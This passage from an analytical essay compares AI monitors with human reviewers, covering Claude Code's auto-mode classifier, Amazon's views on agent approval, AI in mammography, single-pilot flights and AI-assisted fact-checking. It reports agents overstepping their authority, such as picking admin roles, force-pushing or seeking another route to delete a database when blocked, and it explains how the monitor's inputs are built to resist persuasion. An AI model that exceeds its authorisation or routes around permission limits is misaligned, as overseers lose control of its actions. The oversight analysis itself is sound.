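A checker that shares errors with the system it checks can still do better than a human reviewer who catches very little, so the comparison depends largely on how much reviewers catch. Premise 1 of the erosion argument is that human review as practised misses too much. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, allows an unusually direct test of this premise, because the company measured how users reviewed the agent's actions and then handed most of that reviewing to another AI model.

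Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. It used to ask the user before changing a file or running most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic described an alternative called auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, judges whether an action is safe and approves or blocks it. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

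### Approving commands, rejecting plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives a figure of 97 per cent. Anthropic takes this second figure as a sign that many people click through by reflex.

The figure alone is weak evidence of that. Most commands a coding agent runs are harmless, and a careful user would approve all of those. The classifier that replaced the users lets through 99.6 per cent of ordinary actions, so by this measure it is more permissive than they were. As with the Spanish police officers and their risk program, the agreement may only show that the system is usually right.

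The settings people chose show that many had stopped reviewing commands, which the approval rate misses because it counts only the prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of them had made it broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

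Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts a task. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, thirteen times the rate at which they reject commands. If users approved so many commands only because they were lazy or trusted the agent too much, they should approve plans just as readily.

Users are better placed to review a plan than a permission prompt. A plan is in ordinary language, and the user is the best authority on whether it describes what they want. They review it once, before any work has been done, so rejecting it wastes little work and usually gets them a better plan. A permission prompt shows a line of code, and the user has to work out what it would affect to judge whether running it would do damage. These prompts arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often while the user is busy with something else, and nearly all the earlier ones were fine.

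Still, a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't always mean the user caught a fault. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, and people who ask for plans may be more careful to begin with. A fair comparison would require planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users find it. The 39 per cent figure does show that these users will refuse the agent when they have a question they can answer, so a company could try asking fewer and better questions before concluding that people are bad at reviewing.

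### Brandwine's case against routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, puts more of the blame on people. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), an interview for the technology news site The Register, he argues that humans "are not terribly consistent" and that nobody should treat their approval as the gold standard. He says that people asked to approve an agent's actions over and over will do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He would use human approval only where it is absolutely needed, and not at high speed.

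This draws on the normalisation of deviance, an idea he has lectured on since 2017. People in an organisation take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. In his example, a new member of staff in a hospital emergency department jumps at every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, they stop responding, and eventually a patient in real danger gets no help.

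The story of the nurse is a good example, but it doesn't quite support the conclusion drawn from it. She is responding to an automated monitor that raises too many false alarms, not approving a machine's work, so the story is as much about a badly tuned automated fix as about human weakness. Both situations involve a long run of requests that turn out not to matter. Either taking the person out or cutting the number of pointless requests could address this.

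According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Amazon instead holds a named person responsible for everything an agent does, even when that person approves none of the individual steps. Each agent has its own identity, so a log entry reads "this agent did this on behalf of Eric". This may well make Eric think harder before he deploys an agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from executing a bad command. To prevent that, Amazon relies on limits to what agents may do: fixed bans on destructive actions, a ceiling on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions that software generates for each task.

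Brandwine admits that agents try to get around such limits. An agent asked to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it. If the agent learns only that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to delete it. Telling the agent why the action would do harm has worked much better, he says.

He gives no measurements in either account, and Amazon, which sells tools for building agents, gains if customers worry less about the lack of a human check. But AWS, its cloud business, still documents how to pause an agent's work until a reviewer has decided, which fits his view that approval is worth having in a few places.

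### How the classifier works

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks whether an action uses a tool from a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. If it does, the action runs. Commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter, also run. Broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, don't apply while auto mode is on, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

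Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead. The user can inspect and undo them later through version control, software that records every change. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, requests to launch more agents and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March) working from written instructions. It is instructed to judge what an action would do, however the command is worded, and is given a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk, switching off logging, or changing shared systems without review. It then considers a short list of exceptions and, last, what the user has authorised. Anything the agent decided to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up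 my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

The check has two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no, without reasoning. Most actions pass and run at once. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and stops the action only if it again decides to block it.

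The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes everything the agent wrote about those actions, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent that has overstepped will often have a plausible justification, such as that the user implicitly approved the step earlier, and a classifier that reads it may accept it. Anthropic also removes what the agent's tools return, such as the contents of files.

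Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Including the agent's commentary and the tools' output made it do worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. When given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In the version Anthropic chose, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented.

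This gives the classifier some of the independence of information described in the previous section. It is less independent in other respects, because Anthropic trained both models and both interpret the same request from the same user.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier caught Claude choosing a role with full administrative control of the cloud account when someone had asked for read-only access to billing records. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user. People are therefore a backstop only for actions the classifier keeps refusing, and they don't see the ones it wrongly approves.

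### What the second stage costs

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 overeager actions) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

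The second stage can only make misses more common. It never reviews actions that the first stage passed, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed, and it sometimes releases a dangerous action. The formula for joint misses assumes that either check can stop a fault. Here both checks must flag a fault to stop it, so adding the second reduces false alarms but increases misses. An organisation faces the same choice whenever it has a person review a checker's decisions. A reviewer who can only overturn refusals will reduce false alarms but never reduce misses.

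Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. Most programmers would probably accept that if the action could destroy an afternoon's work, but not if it could delete their customers' records.

The 17 per cent figure is also rough. It comes from nine misses in 52, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 9 and 30 per cent. The increase itself is not in doubt, because misses also rose from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent on a larger set of 1,000 artificial cases in which data left the company.

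In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

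The classifier read too much into the request, just as the agent had, even without seeing the agent's reasoning. Hiding that reasoning can't remove an error that both make in interpreting ordinary speech. The person who typed the request can judge its meaning independently, because they know what they meant. At least some of the 52 cases are in the set because an employee saw the action and refused it.

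In March, Anthropic judged its auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who approved each action carefully.

### 1,053 planted commands

Anthropic tried to measure how many people check each action carefully before approving it. It used a planted error, which is a known fault inserted into the work to see whether a reviewer catches it. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

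The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, which means that both blocked the same 137 commands.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
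| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These results strongly support premise 1 for permission prompts. Reviewers missed 86 per cent of visibly dangerous commands. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, the decline Brandwine described. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain only a small part of the gap between reviewers and the classifier, because even fresh reviewers were far behind it.

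The table also shows how much the testers would have added as a second check. Tester and classifier together caught 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, which raises detection from 89.0 per cent to 89.6. To keep that second check, Anthropic would have needed people to go on answering every prompt.

The testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed (6 of 116). If every command were a separate case, a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But if many testers got the same few commands, a single command that was hard for everybody could produce it. Presumably some commands had less obvious warning signs, so both people and the classifier were more likely to miss them.

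But the overlap explains less than the testers' low detection rate does. A reviewer who catches one fault in seven can't add much to a good checker, even when the two make different errors. If the errors here had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six, and detection would have reached only 90.5 per cent.

### How far to trust the comparison

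Anthropic was assessing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. It has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who had adopted auto mode, users shipped about 25 per cent more sets of code changes. Using an outside vendor and not telling the testers the purpose are real safeguards, but Anthropic still decided what to test and which commands counted as dangerous.

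A more serious limitation is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects. They had nothing to lose if a command wiped a database, and they lacked the knowledge that makes a user's review valuable, such as whether anyone still needs an old branch or which of two servers the customers use. Because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the study mostly measured whether testers read the prompts. It couldn't measure how well they would judge consent, which is where the classifier tends to fail in real use.

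So the six catches probably understate what an attentive owner would contribute. Suppose owners catch 41 per cent of faults, three times the testers' rate, and the same share of the faults the classifier misses. The classifier alone would still catch more than twice as many faults as they would, but adding their review would raise detection from 89.0 to about 93.5 per cent and remove two-fifths of the remaining misses. The case for replacing a human reviewer with the classifier therefore holds even if the testers' catch rate is far too low, but in that case it would be wrong to conclude that a human reviewer adds nothing.

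The published results also omit the testers' false alarm rate. The testers blocked so little work overall that they probably didn't block much sound work, but a full comparison needs rates for both kinds of error.

Anthropic also studied sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged from May to June 2026, using data from customers who had agreed to this use. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request from the user, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

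These sessions are more realistic than the tester study, but they are weaker evidence about cause. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random. The documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so people may well have chosen it for jobs where errors do the most damage. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged trivial matters more readily in one mode, that mode would look safer than it is.

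Using a model as the grader could undercount unintended harms in auto mode. A harm counted as unintended only if the user hadn't explicitly requested it, and the classifier's usual mistake is to treat an action as requested when it wasn't. A grader that made the same mistake would label some of the harms the classifier missed as requested and leave them out of auto mode's count. People could grade a random sample of the same sessions to measure how much this matters.

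Despite the evidence, Anthropic still recommends human review in some cases. In both March and August, it advised users to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. Claude Code also doesn't automatically approve a few things in any mode, including tools that the user has set a rule to ask about first.

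Sending the most dangerous work to human reviewers makes sense if the reviewer knows the system, looks at only a handful of commands and expects that one might be wrong. Nobody in the tester study, where reviewers caught 13.6 per cent, was in that position. It's reasonable to expect careful review to do better, but the figures that justify auto mode for routine work don't measure it. A company that relies on careful review for its most important systems should plant some errors of its own to see how many its reviewers catch.

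### One radiologist in place of two

Breast cancer screening is a better-controlled case, because researchers have replaced a second person with software in a randomised trial. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main result.

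In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists. One radiologist still read every mammogram, but a second read only those with a score of 10, the highest risk. An earlier analysis had found that this arrangement cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They are a particularly good measure of a review because, unlike most faults that get past every check, a missed cancer that keeps growing usually comes to light when the patient returns. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, since some weren't visible at the time. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026),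 estimates suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20 per cent. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end corresponds to 18 per cent more interval cancers in the AI group, which is just inside the margin.

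The trial therefore passed its test, but it did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. The press release on ecancer says that AI support reduces these cancers by 12 per cent, but an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that the reduction was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of a third to a modest increase.

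Screening detected a larger share of cancers with AI, finding 338 of 420 in the AI group (a sensitivity of 80.5 per cent) and 262 of 355 in the control group (73.8 per cent). Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both. It is less clear how much the extra detection helped, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but interval cancers fell by only 11. The other 65 may be cancers that would have appeared in later years, in which case finding them early is a benefit, or some may never have caused trouble. The expert panel leans towards a benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

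In MASAI, the software both chose which mammograms got a second reader and marked the images to help the remaining readers, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. If the marks produced most of the benefit, a programme that used the software only to reduce second readings would miss most of it.

The software may also miss many of the cancers that radiologists miss. In Norwegian screening records, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had detected but to only 45 per cent of interval cancers, which two readers had not detected. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 per cent but did not change the second. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would go to a single reader. Some of these were surely not visible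 on the mammogram, so the overlap is partly due to the limits of mammography.

Other designs replace more of the human reading, or none of it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader entirely with Google's software on past British cases, and found that this detected 17.7 per cent more cancers and cut reading time by 32 per cent. The researchers then ran the software live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the new images differed from the old ones. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, AI software joined two radiologists who did not see its results, and it could send a case to their joint conference even if neither had flagged it. This design keeps all the human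 reading and makes the software's opinion more independent, but it doesn't reduce the radiologists' work.

The MASAI researchers don't think their result supports removing radiologists entirely, and Gommers has pointed out that the method still needs at least one. The trial also took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. A less experienced radiologist working alone might miss more.

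### One pilot in place of two

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a similar saving in the cockpit. On long flights, one pilot would fly the cruise alone, with more automation, while the other sleeps, so airlines could fly long routes with fewer pilots. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of whether it could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that it would be.

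Their first reason is that a second pilot can notice when the first falls ill without collapsing. The colleague may see closing eyes, sweating or a change in skin colour, or notice an input that makes no sense, and can then ask a question. In an early simulation of such cases, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to realise that something was wrong. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that can measure every form of incapacity, and those they identified were slower and less accurate than a person. Software that looks for illogical inputs is of little use during cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. A member of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every fifteen minutes, but that might be too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

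The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In a simulator experiment, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin at first chose the wrong airport to divert to. The error went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. This is only one incident, but it shows the kind of error a second pilot can help catch. An automated system can cross-check predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot has set a particular altitude. Rutten and colleagues found no technical substitute for the second pilot when decisions depend on the weather, a patient's condition and the airports within reach, so a pilot flying alone has to check their own decisions.

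A sleeping pilot is a poor backup in an emergency. Grogginess after waking can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The procedure the researchers tested made the pilot wait after waking before taking part, and most crews found this hard to follow when something was going wrong. Some emergencies also leave no time to wait. If a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask within the 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness people have at that altitude.

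The pilot who stays awake is not much better off. In another experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Finally, the solo stretches under study lasted up to two and a half hours, and healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours on average. A pilot who has to leave the seat is effectively incapacitated while the other pilot is still waking up.

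None of this proves that flying with one pilot awake is more dangerous. Crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted solo stretch, although the second pilot was awake and in the cockpit by then, and there were few participants. The manufacturers had not disclosed details of their planned systems, so Rutten and colleagues often couldn't judge whether these would work. The finding is that those who want to remove the second pilot have to prove that doing so is equally safe. Modern airliner accidents are so rare that an experienced crew's performance in a few simulator sessions can't prove this.

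EASA has accepted the conclusion and will concentrate its rule-making on new cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves its worth there. This is slower than Anthropic's approach, and waiting would have had its own drawback for a coding agent whose users were already approving nearly everything. Its great advantage is that the equipment and the second pilot will operate together on real flights. If airlines record what each of them catches, they can make the same four-cell comparison that Anthropic's testers and classifier provided, and see how often the second pilot catches something the equipment missed.

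## AI assistance for the human reviewer

An organisation can use AI in oversight and still leave the decision to a human reviewer. The AI prepares the case by finding relevant documents, pointing out possible faults or suggesting a conclusion, so the reviewer works from material the AI has selected and interpreted. The reviewer may then adopt the AI's mistakes. This is one way that Premise 2 of the erosion argument, that a repair misses some of the same faults as the system it checks, can turn out to be true.

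### What the assistant hands over

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested an assistant that helps people check facts in text written by AI. In its example, the reviewer checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The assistant searches the web and shows quotations as evidence: adults need 40 mg a day, 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, and fresh strawberries generally contain between 5 and 50 mg per 100 g. It can add an argument, which splits the sentence into separate claims and explains that 58.8 mg makes strawberries a good source. It can also give a verdict, "Accurate", and a confidence score of 95 per cent.

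A reviewer who reads the quotations can see that two of them disagree, and that at 5 mg of vitamin C per 100 g, strawberries would be a rather poor source. The argument includes only the higher figure, so a reviewer who relies on it accepts that choice. If the assistant overlooks a claim when it splits up the sentence, the reviewer may never check that claim. A reviewer who relies on the verdict also accepts the definition of error behind it, in this case how much vitamin C makes a source "good".

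The confidence score is easy to misread because it measures only consistency. The assistant attempts each sentence 50 times, and the score is the share of valid attempts that reach the most common verdict. If the assistant misreads a source the same way every time, it will give a wrong verdict with a high score, which will discourage the reviewer from checking the source.

An assistant that supplies only evidence influences the reviewer less than one that also gives a verdict, because the reviewer still has to reach a conclusion. But the assistant still influences the reviewer by choosing which quotations to show. For example, a reviewer who sees one country's recommended intake may not think to look up another's.

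### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The assistant was also a Gemini model, trained on human-written fact-checks. It was therefore from the same family as the system it was checking, although its web searches gave it information from outside the original answer.

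Working alone, the assistant rated 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. The researchers recruited 475 people online without selecting them for skill at fact-checking, and individually these raters averaged 75.1 per cent. Several people rated each sentence, and taking their most common answer raised human accuracy to 80.6 per cent, still well below the assistant's.

The AI's lead disappeared on the sentences it was least sure of. Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, and kept its verdict on the other 1,638. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human majority 71.3 per cent, or about 169 sentences against 200. Overall accuracy rises by the share of cases that people take over, multiplied by their advantage on those cases:

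87.7 + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 87.7 + 1.6 = 89.3 per cent

This works because the threshold depends on the AI's confidence rather than the reviewers' workload, and that confidence was a fairly good guide to the AI's accuracy. People were also less accurate on sentences the AI was unsure about, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's did.

The AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that people did not review. These errors made up roughly 60 per cent of those left after routing, and even perfect review of the other 280 sentences could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5 per cent. Sending people many more sentences wouldn't have helped, because routing no longer beat the AI alone when the threshold was above 74 per cent confidence. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably inflates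 the result slightly.

### Evidence helped, but verdicts misled

In the next round, ten groups of about 72 people rated the doubtful sentences. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual reviewers in three of these groups on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence.

| What reviewers saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | Overall |
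|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 per cent figure is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and how often the AI was right on these sentences. Reasoning and a verdict together helped reviewers most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the overall gain was small and could have been chance. Evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A verdict alone did no statistically clear harm, but a verdict with a confidence score did.

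The harm from verdicts with reasoning is statistically well established. The overall benefit of evidence is less certain. Of the nine forms of help, only evidence showed a clear gain, and when nine are tested, there is a fair chance that one will show a gain that large by luck.

If these rates held for other sets of cases, showing the reviewer the AI's full output would be the best option only where the AI was right between about 74 and 76 per cent of the time. Below that range, showing evidence alone would work better, and above it, the AI would do better with no reviewer. The rates come from hard sentences and would surely change on easier ones, but the problem is general. A verdict helps most in cases where the AI is usually right, which are the ones that least need a second opinion.

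Paying reviewers for accuracy didn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80 per cent right, but when the AI was wrong, reviewers who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided reviewers.

Incentives had more effect in a study where people could decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions and making sure the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them follow the AI less, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

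Since the advice was always wrong, these experiments can't show whether AI help does more good than harm. They do point to a loss that accuracy scores can miss. When a reviewer says "I can't tell", the organisation has a reason to send the case to someone with more time or expertise, but a reviewer who sees a plausible verdict on the screen may no longer say so.

### The benefit disappeared with practice

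To measure how much evidence could improve routing, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from 264 people, who all saw the search results and evidence. Their majority answer was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining these answers with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for routing to unaided people and 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. This is one of the few realistic demonstrations that people can improve on the results of an AI that is better than they are at the task as a whole.

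But this round was open to people who had taken part before, while the unaided raters in the earlier comparison were new to the task. Results from a later round, with larger groups from the same pool, suggest that practice accounted for much of the gain. Unaided raters in that round got 74.1 per cent of the doubtful sentences right, up from 67.3 per cent. That 6.8-point rise is slightly larger than the 6-point gain less experienced raters had got from evidence, though some of it may be due to weaker raters leaving the pool.

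The evidence made no clear difference for these practised raters, but showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, reduced their accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. Routing still outperformed the AI alone in all three cases, reaching 90.3 per cent with unaided raters, 90.5 per cent with evidence and 88.9 per cent with the full display.

A company that tested the full display on its first reviewers might see a slight improvement and leave it in place. A year later, the display could be making the same reviewers perform worse, and the company's records would not show this unless some reviewers were still working without help. The evidence-only display would have been a safer choice, since it lost its benefit without doing harm, although every form of help made people slower. A company therefore needs to keep comparing aided and unaided reviewers as they gain experience,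 and it may want one display for new staff and another, or none, for experienced staff. It also needs to repeat the comparison when it updates the AI, because a better model will have low confidence in different cases.

### Routing on a wider range of tasks

Jain later led a study of whether these results extend beyond fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with about 420 people on questions about science, long documents, facts on the web and signs of deception in AI transcripts. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the human majority 49.9 per cent. The best routing method reached 69.3 per cent, or about four more correct answers than the model alone. The study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain may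 not be real.

People and the AI often failed on the same questions. The human majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of all questions, but if their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 15.5 per cent. By the formula for joint misses, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between their errors, partly because some sets of questions were very hard for everyone.

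Even with that overlap, perfect routing would have gained 8.9 points, but actual routing gained 0.4. The AI's confidence did not track its accuracy closely enough to identify the questions that people would have answered better. On the three sets of deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Those deception tasks are among the most relevant to AI oversight, and on two of the three sets people caught different problems from the AI. In transcripts of a tutor with a hidden goal, people recognised social manipulation while the AI recognised technical threats, and people did slightly better overall. In transcripts of agents carrying out office tasks, people noticed everyday fraud while the AI detected sabotage within routine operations. An organisation that sent people only the transcripts the AI was unsure about would have lost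 much of what people could add. Sending every transcript to both, or sending some kinds of task to people regardless of the AI's confidence, would work better.

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance. But people did no worse than unaided raters on the questions the AI got wrong, so the suggestions failed to help there but did not do the harm that DeepMind's verdicts did. Participants also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

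The other method had the AI break each question into parts, answer the ones it was confident about, pass the rest to a person and combine the results. It seemed to help with long documents, factual searches and very difficult academic questions, though the numbers were small. It failed on deception, where the majority judged nine of 17 transcripts correctly without help and none with the AI's breakdown. The AI had divided up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the assistant in the transcript was behaving suspiciously. The premise people inherited from the AI was the question itself, so even if they answered every part well, they couldn't report the fault.

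The raters were not specialists, and they were allowed to use the internet and other AI tools even in the unaided condition, which may have made the AI's help look less valuable. Experts working with a current model might also make different errors. The contrast with DeepMind's results is still a reason for an organisation to check, before it adopts routing, whether the AI's accuracy falls when its confidence does and whether its reviewers' accuracy falls less.

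### Recommendations with and without reasons

Many organisations ask for explanations, hoping they will help reviewers catch bad recommendations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 people who screened 48 proposals in a global health competition. According to a UMass seminar announcement, 72 were experts, the rest were community volunteers, and the AI was GPT-4. Some screened without AI, some saw only its recommendation to accept or reject, and others also saw written reasons.

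Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI assistance were 19 per cent more likely than those without it to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Screeners who also saw the AI's reasons followed its recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than those of screeners who saw only the recommendation. They were more likely to follow reasons that were persuasive and consistent across criteria, and an AI can produce such reasons for bad recommendations as well as good ones.

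Accounts of the experiment differ on whether AI recommendations with reasons were better than no AI. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than the unaided group. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and adding reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that should have gone forward. In both versions, the reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. The experiment judged decisions against the opinion of an independent expert panel, so some of the "wrong" rejections may have been defensible disagreements about unusual ideas.

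Bare recommendations helped here, but verdicts didn't clearly help in DeepMind's study, probably because DeepMind tested them on sentences for which the AI was less accurate than the reviewers. If an AI is usually better than the person, following it more often improves the results, whatever this does to the person's independence.

Experts can also benefit from a definite recommendation without just copying it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians who received a recommended treatment chose the best option 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for those who received a list of options to avoid. Following every recommendation would have led to the best choice in fewer than a third of cases, so the physicians must have rejected bad ones fairly often. No form of advice was clearly better than no advice.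 The result still counts against a general rule of never showing reviewers a recommendation, because one may be a useful starting point for people who know enough to reject it when it is poor.

Explanations can take up attention that the work itself needs. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test in which eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were meant to judge. People liked having explanations, but accepted about as many of the AI's suggestions as before. A company that asked its reviewers whether explanations helped would probably get a favourable answer and learn little about how many faults the reviewers caught.

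An explanation is more likely to help if checking it is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading exercise in which people could check an AI's summary by doing the reading themselves or by studying its explanation. Both took the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either. A short quotation with a link is much easier to check, which may partly explain why DeepMind's evidence worked better than its arguments.

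### Critics and debate

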